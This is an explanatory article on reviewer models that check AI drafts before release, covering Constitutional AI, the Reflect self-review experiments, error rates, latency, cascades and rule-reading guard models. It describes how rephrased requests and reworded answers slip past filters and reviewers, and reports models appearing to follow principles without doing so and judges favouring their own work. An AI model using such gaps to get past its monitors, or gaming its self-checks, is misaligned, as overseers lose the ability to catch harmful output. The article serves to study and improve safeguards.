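# Constitutional AI review as a second-layer guardrail: how a reviewer model checks drafts, what it costs and what it misses

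## How a reviewer model checks a draft before release

A reviewer model is an AI system that judges another AI system's answer before a user reads it, or while the user is reading. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write what their operators have forbidden. Developers train the models to refuse, but the training occasionally fails, so operators add separate checks, called guardrails, that run when the model is used. One guardrail checks the request before the model answers, and a second, the reviewer model, checks the answer. If the reviewer model works from written principles, these are called a constitution, a term that comes from a 2022 training method. The hard case is a forbidden request that someone has reworded until the first guardrail lets it through.

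### One request, from filter to reader

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's wifi network. The request first goes through an input filter, which might be a list of banned phrases or a classifier (a model that returns a label or a score instead of prose). If the filter blocks the request, the user gets a refusal and the large, expensive drafting model never runs. Otherwise the drafting model starts on an answer, though it may still refuse because it was trained to. OpenAI describes trained refusal in its GPT-6 models as one layer of a larger stack. The reviewer model has a violation to catch only when both the filter and the trained refusal have failed.

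The reviewer reads the draft, usually together with the request, because "yes, the second option works best" could be harmless or terrible depending on the question. It returns a verdict, or a score that the operator compares with a threshold. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on one such reviewer, most production systems use guard models to check both inputs and outputs.

If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the draft goes out. If it flags the draft, the operator can redact the answer, refuse, or generate a new one, according to hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* Generating a new answer still gives the user a response, but the new draft must also be checked. A milder option than refusing is to hand the request to a less capable model, which is what happens when a biology classifier fires on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 (*Improving Fable 5's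 biology safeguards*, 2026). Sending the case to a person is the slowest option, and few users will wait for it, so human review tends to happen afterwards, on logs. For this kind of review, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues built a classifier that scores stored conversations so that staff can read the worst ones first (*Iris Content Guard*, 2026).

*Output guardrails* (July 2024) reported that testers of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for the British government's website, had drawn out problem answers that better prompting did not seem able to fix. The developers considered a separate reviewer call for each rule, which would have been easier to inspect, but chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o covering all the rules because it saved tokens, time and money. They worried most about blocking good answers and were willing to accept missed violations during the closed pilot.

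### A training method that lent its name

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, did much to popularize the idea of checking a draft against principles. On the surface, its procedure closely resembles a live reviewer. The researchers asked a model trained only to be helpful for help breaking into someone's wifi, and it recommended an app. They then told the model to identify how its answer was harmful, and it wrote that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, the model advised against the break-in. Each round of critique and rewriting used one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the team ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts.

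All of this produced training data. The team fine-tuned a fresh model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. In a second phase, that model generated pairs of answers, and another model picked the less harmful of each pair according to a principle. Those picks trained a scoring model, whose scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. When a user later asked the finished model a question, it generated one answer, which went to the user without a critique.

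People often miss that Constitutional AI is a training method. JumpCloud's *What Is Constitutional AI?* describes it as having phases "during both training and inference", inference being the moment of use. A Stanford laboratory's page for the paper by Bai and colleagues begins "Imagine an AI that polices itself", which is easily misread as describing a check during use. But Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from 2023, places both uses of the principles in training. The much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is also used in training, where Claude uses it to write synthetic conversations and rank possible responses.

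The difference matters because the two uses tolerate different mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that for large models skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to the revisions. The first revision removed most of the harm anyway. In one example they print, about stealing from a grocery store, the second critique calls the revised answer perfect. The third critique, of nearly the same text, demands a sterner tone, and the fourth worries that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. For training this hardly matters, since the critique only has to nudge the rewrite in the right direction. A live reviewer that blocks whenever its critique finds fault would have withheld a perfectly good answer, twice. (The critic was a 2022 model, and current ones are far more capable, but the asymmetry stays.)

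Checking every live answer against written rules lets an operator change those rules without retraining anything, as *Think Before You Act* (2026) points out in proposing rules for AI agents. *Reflect* (2026) moves critique and revision to the moment of use for similar reasons. The later *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) combines training with run-time checking by training a model to write a draft, a critique and a final answer in one go, against whatever constitution the operator supplies. Developers can also use a constitution to train the reviewer instead of the drafting model, as Anthropic does for the biology classifier mentioned above. That constitution is a set of rules about allowed and restricted content, separate from the one that describes Claude's character.

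### Rephrased requests and reworded answers

"Does the reviewer catch rephrased violations?" is really two questions, and they may well have different answers.

In a rephrased request, the user rewords a forbidden question to make its purpose less obvious. The input filter checks only the reworded question. But the user still wants a usable answer, and a drafting model that infers the purpose will often write an openly harmful one, which then goes to the reviewer. Na (2026) writes in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that the evidence that a response is harmful "is usually stated in the response itself". Judging a draft therefore requires less guessing about intent than judging a request.

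A reworded answer is a different problem from a disguised request, because the draft itself, which the reviewer relies on, expresses the forbidden content in words the reviewer may not recognise. Rules that match exact strings cannot catch this, but a learned reviewer might. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), which builds such rules for streamed text, acknowledges that they do not resolve paraphrase "as a learned guard can". Both problems can occur together when the drafting model answers a disguised request in the same disguised terms, and the reviewer's advantage then shrinks or disappears.

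So a reviewer should do better on rephrased requests than on reworded answers. Whether answers are generally easier to judge than requests is less settled than Na suggests. Ovalle and colleagues tuned each classifier to flag at most 5% of safe items. Their own classifier then caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers, which fits Na's view. But the runners-up, a different model for each task, caught 66.1% of requests and 65.7% of answers, almost no difference. The panel of language models that labelled the training data agreed with the human majority on 88% of requests but only 83% of answers, which suggests, if anything, that answers are harder to judge. The advantage seems to come more from training particular reviewers for the job than from checking answers instead of requests.

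These figures also come from general collections of harmful text. The relevant measure for a second layer is the incremental catch rate, which is the share of violations missed by the input filter that the reviewer stops. It can differ a lot from the reviewer's overall score. Suppose the filter and the reviewer would each catch 80% of violations on their own. If their errors are independent, the reviewer stops 80% of what the filter missed, and 4% of violations reach users. If they miss the same violations, the reviewer stops none of what the filter missed, and 20% reach users.

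### Counting the mistakes

A reviewer can go wrong in two directions. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable drafts that it flags. The false negative rate is the share of violating drafts that it passes. Recall is the share of violating drafts that it flags, so recall and the false negative rate add up to one. Precision looks from the other end: of all the drafts the reviewer flagged, how many really were violations? F1 folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

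F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean sits near the lower of the two, so a reviewer cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

Precision depends on how common violations are, so a reviewer with good test scores can still disappoint in a product. If 0.1% of one million drafts violate the rules, a reviewer with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate will correctly flag 800 drafts and wrongly flag 9,990, for a precision of about 7%.

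| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating drafts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable drafts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

The reviewer stops 800 violations and flags 9,990 good drafts, so its precision is 800 / 10,790, or about 7%, and its F1 is 0.14. On a benchmark where half the drafts violate the rules, the same reviewer would have a precision of almost 99% and an F1 of 0.88. To reach even 50% precision on live traffic at the same recall, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.08%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) shows the same effect for video-call scams: at a prevalence of 0.1%, precision is 47.4% even when 99.9% of honest calls are not flagged.

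The example's rate of 0.1% looks reasonable for serious violations but much too low for trivial ones. OpenAI simulated 50,319 internal coding tasks and counted severe flags for misaligned behaviour in 0.083% of them with GPT-6 Sol and 0.131% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Milder flags appeared in 14.80% and 19.67%, respectively. These figures are for coding agents, so they provide little direct evidence about chatbot answers.

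F1 also doesn't show how a model performs at different thresholds. Ovalle and colleagues found that the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched their classifier on requests by F1, at 88.5% against 88.8%. But when both were held to 5% false positives, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of harmful requests and the classifier caught 78.6%. Reasoning models, which write out an argument before the verdict, tend to give near-certain probabilities either way, so raising the threshold loses correct detections along with the false alarms. The 5% limit is also meant for people reading logs. Applied to the million drafts above, it would allow nearly 50,000 wrongly stopped answers.

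Operators cannot get any of these rates from a dashboard. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, warns that block rates are not error rates, because an error rate needs examples whose correct label somebody has established independently. Operators can estimate false positives fairly easily by reading a sample of the flagged drafts. Misses are much harder to estimate. In the example, 200 violations lie among 989,210 released drafts, so a person would have to read roughly 5,000 drafts to find one violation.

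### Delay and computing cost

The safest way to run a reviewer is to hold the whole draft back until the verdict is in. For this buffered review the average wait is

delay = drafting time + review time + (share flagged × time to rewrite and re-check)

In *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the average answer has 160 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in 16 sentence-sized chunks, and one call to the reviewer takes 36 milliseconds. At a drafting speed of 80 tokens a second, the draft takes 2 seconds, so the review adds little to the wait. At the example's flag rate of about 1.1%, rewriting adds some 22 milliseconds on average, though a user whose draft needs a rewrite waits around 4 seconds. The main drawback of buffering is that it prevents streaming, in which a chatbot shows an answer as it writes it. With streaming, the first chunk would appear after an eighth of a second,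 but with buffering the user sees nothing for 2 seconds.

Streaming review checks the answer as it grows and can stop it part-way. Everything then depends on whether drafting pauses for the check. If it does, 16 checks of 36 milliseconds add 576 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues let the drafting model carry on with the next chunk while the reviewer reads the last one, and they show the user only chunks that have passed. For n chunks the extra delay is then

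extra delay = review time per chunk + (n − 1) × max(0, review time per chunk − drafting time per chunk)

The second term is zero as long as the reviewer finishes checking each chunk before the drafting model finishes the next. At 160 tokens a second, a chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write and 36 to check, so only the final check adds delay. At 320 tokens a second, the drafting model writes chunks faster than the reviewer can check them, and the formula gives a delay of about 107 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues report 102.5 milliseconds from a simulation that replayed recorded answers.

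Some reviewers are too slow to check every sentence before release. Na found that a reviewer that reasons in writing before each verdict takes about 150 times as long as one that reads the text once and outputs a score. At that ratio, a 36-millisecond check of a sentence would take more than five seconds with written reasoning. Review time also grows with traffic. In *Persona Guardrail*'s tests on a single accelerator chip, 90% of calls finished within the 100-millisecond target at every request rate tested, but at 30 requests a second the slowest 1% no longer did.

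Streaming can also increase false alarms, because a reviewer that checks an answer 16 times has 16 chances to raise one. WildGuard, an open reviewer trained on complete answers, scored an F1 of 95.4% on whole answers in Yu and colleagues' test set. When it checked the same kind of answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.15% of the safe ones at some point. Yu and colleagues' own reviewer, trained on partial answers, had an average false-alarm rate of 7.41% across five test sets, which is far lower but still several times the 1% in the worked example. Users can also pay for blocked answers. When Anthropic blocks an answer midstream, it charges for the input and the text already shown, and any replacement answer from another model costs extra.

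The usual way to afford a slow, careful reviewer is a cascade, in which a cheap check reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious:

cost per draft = cheap check + (share escalated × costly check)

In a cascade, a first check reads every draft and escalates some to a second, more thorough check. If the first check uses 1 unit of compute, the second uses 50, and 2% of drafts are escalated, the cascade averages 2 units per draft, compared with 50 for running the second check on every draft. According to a summary by the security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 use a fast classifier to spot conversations about biology or cyberattacks, and a reasoning model then decides whether the response is acceptable. The safeguards also include probes, which are small classifiers that read the drafting model's internal activations instead of its text. When a probe fires,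 the response stops streaming until a separate check has reached a decision.

A cascade, in which a reviewer model re-judges only what a simpler first check flags, can correct the first check's false positives but not its misses. *SIRF* (2026) reports a live example from fraud-style risk control on an online platform, where a language model re-judges cases flagged by a simpler model and releases good cases equal to about 20% of the simpler model's original false positives. The cascade's recall is the first check's recall multiplied by the reviewer's recall on the cases it receives, so if the first check catches 70% of violations, the whole system can catch at most 70%, however good the reviewer is. If the first check reads only the request, a rephrasing that fooled the input filter may also keep the draft from reaching the reviewer.

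## One model grading and rewriting its own drafts: the Reflect experiments

The easiest reviewer to set up is the drafting model itself, because the operator only has to call it again with a different prompt. *Reflect*, a January 2026 paper by Henry Bell, Caroline Zhang and colleagues, tries this without training anything. The critique and the rewrite look much like those in Constitutional AI, but *Reflect* sends the rewrite to the user instead of adding it to a training set.

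### Draft, score, rewrite

The procedure takes two or three calls to the same model. The model first writes a draft with the whole constitution in its prompt. It then gets a new prompt containing the request, the draft and the principles, and scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If every score is 3 or higher, the user gets the draft. If any principle scores 1 or 2, the model gets another prompt, reasons about the low scores, writes a critique and then writes a revised answer. The critique has to come before the revision because the model writes from left to right, and a later critique could only justify text that already exists.

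One request in the experiments was for ways to cause psychological harm through online trolling. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini, given twelve principles to follow, drafted an answer that declined to give any methods and instead discussed Buddhist compassion and Indigenous restorative practices and described the internet as a garden. The model then scored the draft 4 or 5 on ten of the principles, 1 on gentle humour and 2 on stating degrees of confidence. Its critique called the draft "somewhat heavy". The revised answer kept nearly all of the draft, compared a troll to a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives, and added a paragraph on how certain the effects of harassment are. The review followed the constitution, but the draft had contained nothing harmful to remove.

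The experiments ran only one round of revision, so nothing checks the revised answer for new faults before the user sees it. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about taking lecture notes, its draft mentioned the Industrial Revolution and scored 3 for including US history, but it scored 2 for drawing on local resources. The revision added campus learning centres throughout and dropped the history.

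### How much the review improved the answers

Bell and colleagues wanted a hard test, so they wrote two constitutions with principles that the models had not been trained to follow. The first has twelve principles, including postcolonial critique, a poetic framing and the consequences for seven generations ahead. The second has ten, which include mentioning major events in US history and never refusing outright, even though people wrote the test prompts to provoke harmful answers. The team tested the first constitution on 500 single questions from the SafeRLHF collection and the second on 500 longer conversations from HH-RLHF.

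GPT-4.1, a larger model, scored every draft and every final answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

| Prompts and model | Mean score, draft | Mean score, final | Violations, draft | Violations, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, GPT-4.1-Mini | 4.55 | 4.65 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| SafeRLHF, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.90 | 4.16 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| SafeRLHF, Mistral-7B | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
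| HH-RLHF, GPT-4.1-Mini | 4.22 | 4.60 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.94 | 4.41 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Mistral-7B | 3.96 | 4.18 | 13.8% | 7.7% |

The average scores often barely change, while violations fall by 27% to 81%. Bell and colleagues stress this reduction in rare, serious failures. But the violation rate is an average over principles, and an answer has to satisfy all of them, so violations are not very rare when counted per answer. For GPT-4.1-Mini under twelve principles, the rates work out to about 0.93 violated principles per draft and 0.41 per final answer.

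Most of the gain in conformance also came before the review. GPT-4.1-Mini averaged 1.68 against the twelve principles when its prompt did not mention them. Adding the principles to the prompt raised the average to 4.55, and the review added another tenth of a point.

A smaller test, which is more relevant to guardrails, used the more familiar principles of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1-Mini's violation rate fell from 0.267% before the review to 0.200% after it. If this test also used 500 prompts, that is a drop from four violations to three among 1,500 judgements. Developers already train their models on these principles, so the drafts contained very few violations for a reviewer to catch.

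The judge, GPT-4.1, seems accurate enough for results of this size. In a check with 50 human participants, its verdicts on whether an answer violated a principle matched people's 89% of the time for one constitution and 81% for the other, about as often as people agreed with each other. However, GPT-4.1 comes from the same family as one of the drafting models, and Bell and colleagues think it probably favours answers that list each principle explicitly.

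The self-reviewer may have the same weakness. When the team fine-tuned models on the procedure's revised answers and then ran the procedure on those models, quality sometimes fell. They suspect the models had learned to name the principles in their drafts without really following them, and that the self-evaluation let such drafts through.

### What it costs

The review reduced factual accuracy little, if at all. GPT-4.1-Mini solved 94.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with a bare prompt and 95.1% with the full procedure. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.8%, but the whole drop appeared when the principles were added to the prompt, before any review.

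Bell and colleagues say the procedure uses 2 to 5 times fewer tokens than their adaptation of Self-Refine, an earlier self-correction method. An operator will care more about how it compares with a single answer that has the principles in its prompt. Under the twelve principles, that answer took 742 tokens on average and the full procedure took 3,717, or 5 times as many. Under the three familiar principles, the ratio was 3.7. One round of the adapted Self-Refine used 7,277 tokens under the twelve principles, but it left violations at 1.8%, compared with 3.5% for the full procedure.

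Token totals understate the delay because a model reads much faster than it writes. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, the November 2026 follow-up by largely the same team, reports an average of 238 written tokens for a single answer and 805 with the prompted review. The version trained to draft, critique and revise in one go wrote 1,424, although it used fewer tokens in total than the prompted review because it did not have to reread everything. At the 80 tokens a second assumed earlier, the writing takes about 3, 10 and 18 seconds respectively.

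### Spotting violations and avoiding them

Bell and colleagues explain their results by claiming that models are generally better at identifying violations in their own answers than at avoiding them. The results fit this claim but don't establish it, since a second attempt can beat the first simply because the model gets another try with more text to work from. A direct test would compare the model's scores for each draft with the judge's to measure how many violations the model spots. Bell and colleagues report only that the self-evaluation tends to raise false alarms. The follow-up presents the claim more cautiously, as "one hypothesis".

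The follow-up offers some evidence against it. The team switched to ordinary principles gathered from people, such as being friendly, and chose Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge because it came from a different family than the judges used in training. They also replaced the 1-to-5 scores with a decision to keep or revise. Across the evaluation sets, Qwen-3.8-27B marked 21% of its drafts for revision. Mistral-7B marked 98.7%, so an operator could learn almost nothing from its decisions about which drafts were bad.

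The paper compares the trained version with plain drafts and with prompted review, so the effect of prompted review alone can be calculated by subtracting one difference from the other. On principles that the training had not used, prompted review cut violations by about 2.9 percentage points for Tulu-3-8B, the model that gained most, and by only 0.04 points for Mistral, despite all its rewriting. The trained version did better, cutting violations by 1.3 to 8.2 points compared with plain drafts. But the four trained models with reported revision rates revised between 91% and 100% of their drafts, so the step of deciding whether to revise made little difference.

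Training the model to review itself showed no clear benefit on harmful requests. Bell and colleagues gave Tulu-3-8B a set of safety principles and tested it on direct requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The attack success rate was 2.5% for the original model and 2.8% for the version trained to review itself, a difference well within the margin of error. Rates this low leave little room for improvement, and direct requests are easier to refuse than adversarial ones. The team had expected explicit self-critique to help against adversarial requests but left that question to future research.

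*Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarises an earlier, more sceptical survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which found no demonstration that prompted models can correct themselves, except on tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction. Adding a missing joke may well be such a task, because the model can detect that the joke is absent and add one without new information. Mistakes in reasoning are harder to correct, because the misunderstanding that produced them is usually still there when the model checks its work.

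Part of the trouble is that models correct fewer errors when the draft is presented as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared in the model's own answer. At that rate, a model that fixed 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would fix about 28 in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap.

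The models had much more trouble catching errors they had made naturally. Even when Tsui presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar effect when models rated code. They evaluated the ratings using AUROC, the probability that a working patch gets a higher rating than a broken one. GPT-5's ratings reached 0.99 when its patches appeared in a fresh prompt, 0.92 when it rated them in answer to a follow-up question in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same response that produced them. The drop depended on whether the patch appeared in the model's own turn, and telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference.

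Reflect pastes the draft into a new prompt, so it should avoid most of this bias. The trained successor writes its draft and critique in a single response. That arrangement did worst in Khullar and colleagues' test, although the successor's training may compensate.

### Giving the review to a different model

The Reflect experiments never used a different model as the reviewer. The closest comparison is in the follow-up, where the team trained Tulu-3-8B with two judges. With the original Tulu model as judge, the trained version beat prompted self-review in 79.7% of comparisons, and with a stronger outside judge, it won 86.9%. This doesn't separate the benefit of a different judge from the benefit of a stronger one.

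Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that using a different model as the reviewer is one way to avoid the bias, but perhaps not the only one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches, even in the formats where GPT-5 did worse, but GPT-5 matched that score on its own patches when it reviewed them in a fresh prompt.

A model can still favor its own work when it grades in a fresh prompt. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models mark answers against one written criterion at a time, much as a constitutional reviewer does. Among answers that failed a criterion, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference.

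On programming tasks, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78 and Qwen 3 235B's was 0.83. On simple instructions that a program can verify, such as using no commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the twelve judges had ratios above 1 by a statistically significant margin. Some judges graded their own output more harshly. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio on medical conversations was 0.71, and *UDA* (2025), which had models choose between pairs of answers, also found that some models underrated their own answers.

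GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio of 20 is probably so high because it made few mistakes about other models' programs, so even a modest number about its own produced a large ratio. The ratio doesn't necessarily mean favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges the result.

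A different reviewer model may also miss that kind of mistake, because models often share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so an operator could catch more violations by blocking whenever any reviewer objects, but every extra reviewer would also add false alarms.

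Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that both err on exactly the same items. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

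effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

The same correlation would weaken a second layer considerably. In the earlier example, where the input filter and the reviewer each miss 20% of violations, a correlation of *r* between their errors gives

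share of the filter's misses that the reviewer also misses = 0.2 + 0.8 × *r*

With an error correlation of 0.39, the reviewer misses about 51% of what got past the filter, and roughly 10% of all violations reach users, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. The 0.39 figure is only a rough guide, because judging sentences is very different from judging harmful drafts. Errors may overlap less between a filter that reads the request and a reviewer that reads the answer, or between a text classifier and a probe, a pairing Anthropic has measured.

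## Reviewers that read an operator's written rules at run time

An operator can also give a separate reviewer written rules along with each draft. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a traditional classifier isn't given the rules and has to infer them from thousands of labelled examples. If the operator changes the rules, somebody has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier, but a reviewer that reads the rules needs neither step.

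In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a reviewer of this kind that anyone can download. It comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It is the public counterpart of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdicts under a policy matched those of human experts.

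### What goes in and what comes out

The operator puts the rules in the system message, a part of the prompt that users normally can't edit, and the text to be judged in the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing the rules in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few short borderline examples. The guide's sample policy, which covers spam, numbers each rule. Rule SP3.d forbids misleading claims, such as a guarantee of 10,000 new followers overnight, while SP0.g allows vague ones, such as "This tool changes lives".

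Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for an advert, and the draft guarantees 10,000 followers. The reviewer receives the spam policy, the request and the draft. It writes out its reasoning and then returns a verdict in whatever format the operator has specified, for example:

`{"violation": 1, "rule_ids": ["SP3.d"], "rationale": "Guarantees a result the seller cannot promise."}`

The rule number shows the operator which rule to reconsider if users complain. If the operator decides such boasts are fine, deleting SP3.d should be enough to let the next advert through. An operator who needs faster reviews can ask for just a 0 or 1, or set the reasoning effort to low.

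Mistral's Shieldstral, from July 2026, is much smaller, at 3 billion parameters, and writes no reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn every rule into a yes-or-no question. The prompt contains an instruction about how strict to be, one question, such as "Does this response promote physical violence?", and the text to judge, which can be a request together with its draft. The model reads all this once and assigns a raw score to each word that could come next. The reviewer keeps only the raw scores for "yes" and "no", *y* and *n*, and combines them:

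violation score = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*)

With raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the violation score is 0.73. The default threshold is 0.5, so the reviewer would flag this draft.

A single score doesn't show which rule was broken, so an operator who wants to know must ask about each rule separately. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used Shieldstral to apply a policy with ten harm labels to posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers made ten calls per post, each containing the whole policy, and chose the highest-scoring label if its score reached the threshold. The extra calls use up much of the saving from a small model, although they can run in parallel.

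gpt-oss-safeguard can take several policies in one prompt, but OpenAI found that each addition costs a little accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from an internal test that counts an answer as correct only if the model's labels are right under every policy at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.1% for the smaller model before its safety training and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These scores look terrible mainly because the measure is so strict. With ten policies and independent errors, 46.3% would mean that the model was right about 93% of the time on each policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used.

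### Does the verdict depend on the rules?

A reviewer can give the right verdict without using the rules, just because the draft resembles harmful text from its training. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested for this by taking texts that violated a rule and deleting only that rule from the list, which should change the verdict to safe. The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82% when that model reasoned first. It changed in only 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply rules supplied at run time.

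DynaGuard-8B's accuracy also fell, from 81.7% to 74.2%, when Li and colleagues shuffled the list without changing the rules. If an operator deleted SP3.d, a reviewer like this might well keep blocking the follower adverts. The special training seems to have taught DynaGuard more about what violations usually look like, and where in the list the relevant rule tends to be, than about how to read the rules.

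Shieldstral's developers tried to prevent this through their training data. They paired the same harmful text with a question it matches and a closely related question it doesn't, so the model couldn't succeed just by recognising harmful text. For example, a text about a kidnapping should get a "no" if the question is about deliberate physical harm. On Mistral's own test of 90 harm categories, which differ from those used in training, Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3%. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which is nearly seven times the size of Shieldstral and reasons at length, scored 94.1%.

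Those scores are less impressive than they look, because the test probably contains more violations than acceptable texts, so a reviewer could score well by flagging everything. In a validation set built the same way, about 62% of the items were violations, and flagging everything would have earned an F1 of 77%. A version of Shieldstral trained only on public safety data scored 61% there and missed more than half of the violations. Adding the purpose-written pairs to the training data raised the score to 84%, and blending several versions of the model raised it to 89%.

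### Reasoning in a fixed order

Reasoning helped in the deletion test, but Li and colleagues see two problems with letting the reviewer reason in free-form text before it answers. The model writes many tokens that have no bearing on the verdict, and each one adds delay. It also tends to give the rules little attention and rely on what it learned in training. OpenAI warns of a related problem: the written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can include policy language that isn't in the rules it was asked to apply. A convincing rationale is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer applied the rule it cites.

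Li and colleagues' own reviewer, Latent Policy Guardrail or LPG, reasons in three fixed stages:

1. It works out what the user really wants, especially if the request takes the form of role-play or a hypothetical.
2. It picks out the few rules that might apply and considers whether the text breaks each one.
3. It gives a short verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe, policy 3".

The first stage is the most relevant to rephrased requests. Li and colleagues say that settling the intent before looking at the rules is more robust than doing both at once, but their ablations (tests that remove one part of a system at a time) don't isolate that stage's effect.

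LPG writes out only the third stage. A language model normally converts its internal state into a word and takes that word as its next input. For the first two stages, LPG skips the word and feeds a transformed copy of the internal state back in, four times for the intent and six times for the rules. To train it, Li and colleagues gave a larger model about 40,000 examples with their correct verdicts and had it write full explanations for them. They then trained LPG on two targets: reaching the same verdicts, and matching, when it gives its verdict, the internal state that follows a full written explanation. Removing the second target lowered accuracy on one benchmark by nearly 20 percentage points.

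Li and colleagues compared LPG with other reviewers on two benchmarks, running one text at a time on a single A100 graphics processor. In GuardSet-X, one rule decides each case. DynaBench averages about 14 rules per case, and they made it harder by shuffling some of the rule lists and deleting the violated rule from others.

| Reviewer | Reasoning | GuardSet-X accuracy | DynaBench accuracy | DynaBench F1 | Average time |
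|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 75.6% | 63.1% | 26.9% | 238 ms |
| DynaGuard-4B | None | 81.0% | 59.5% | 53.2% | 232 ms |
| DynaGuard-8B | None | 81.7% | 71.8% | 56.6% | 1,296 ms |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Written | 77.3% | 65.0% | 55.1% | 8,383 ms |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Written | 63.2% | 57.7% | 27.8% | 4,021 ms |
| LPG-4B | Hidden | 96.9% | 72.2% | 58.8% | 748 ms |

LPG is about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B-Thinking and more accurate on both benchmarks, but it takes three times as long as the fastest reviewers. Its large accuracy lead is limited to GuardSet-X, which also supplied some of its training examples. On DynaBench, it beats DynaGuard-8B by only 0.4 points.

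The ablations show more clearly what reasoning contributes. A version of LPG with the same training but no hidden steps scored 68.1% on DynaBench. Ten hidden steps raised the score to 72.2%, and full written reasoning raised it to 73.1% but took almost five times as long. Reasoning therefore added 4 or 5 points, while the version without it was already about 9 points ahead of DynaGuard-4B, which suggests that better training data mattered more.

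Because the reasoning is hidden, the operator gets a rule number but no rationale. Li and colleagues also measure accuracy only for the choice between safe and unsafe, so their results don't show how often LPG gives the right rule number.

### Time and money per check

Supplying the rules with every draft can add little computation, because the rules are identical on every call. In *Persona Guardrail*, instructions and policy text make up about 93% of what the reviewer reads. The server can process that part once, store the result and afterwards process only the new text. The reviewer answers with a single token, and the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads between 5 and 50 requests a second.

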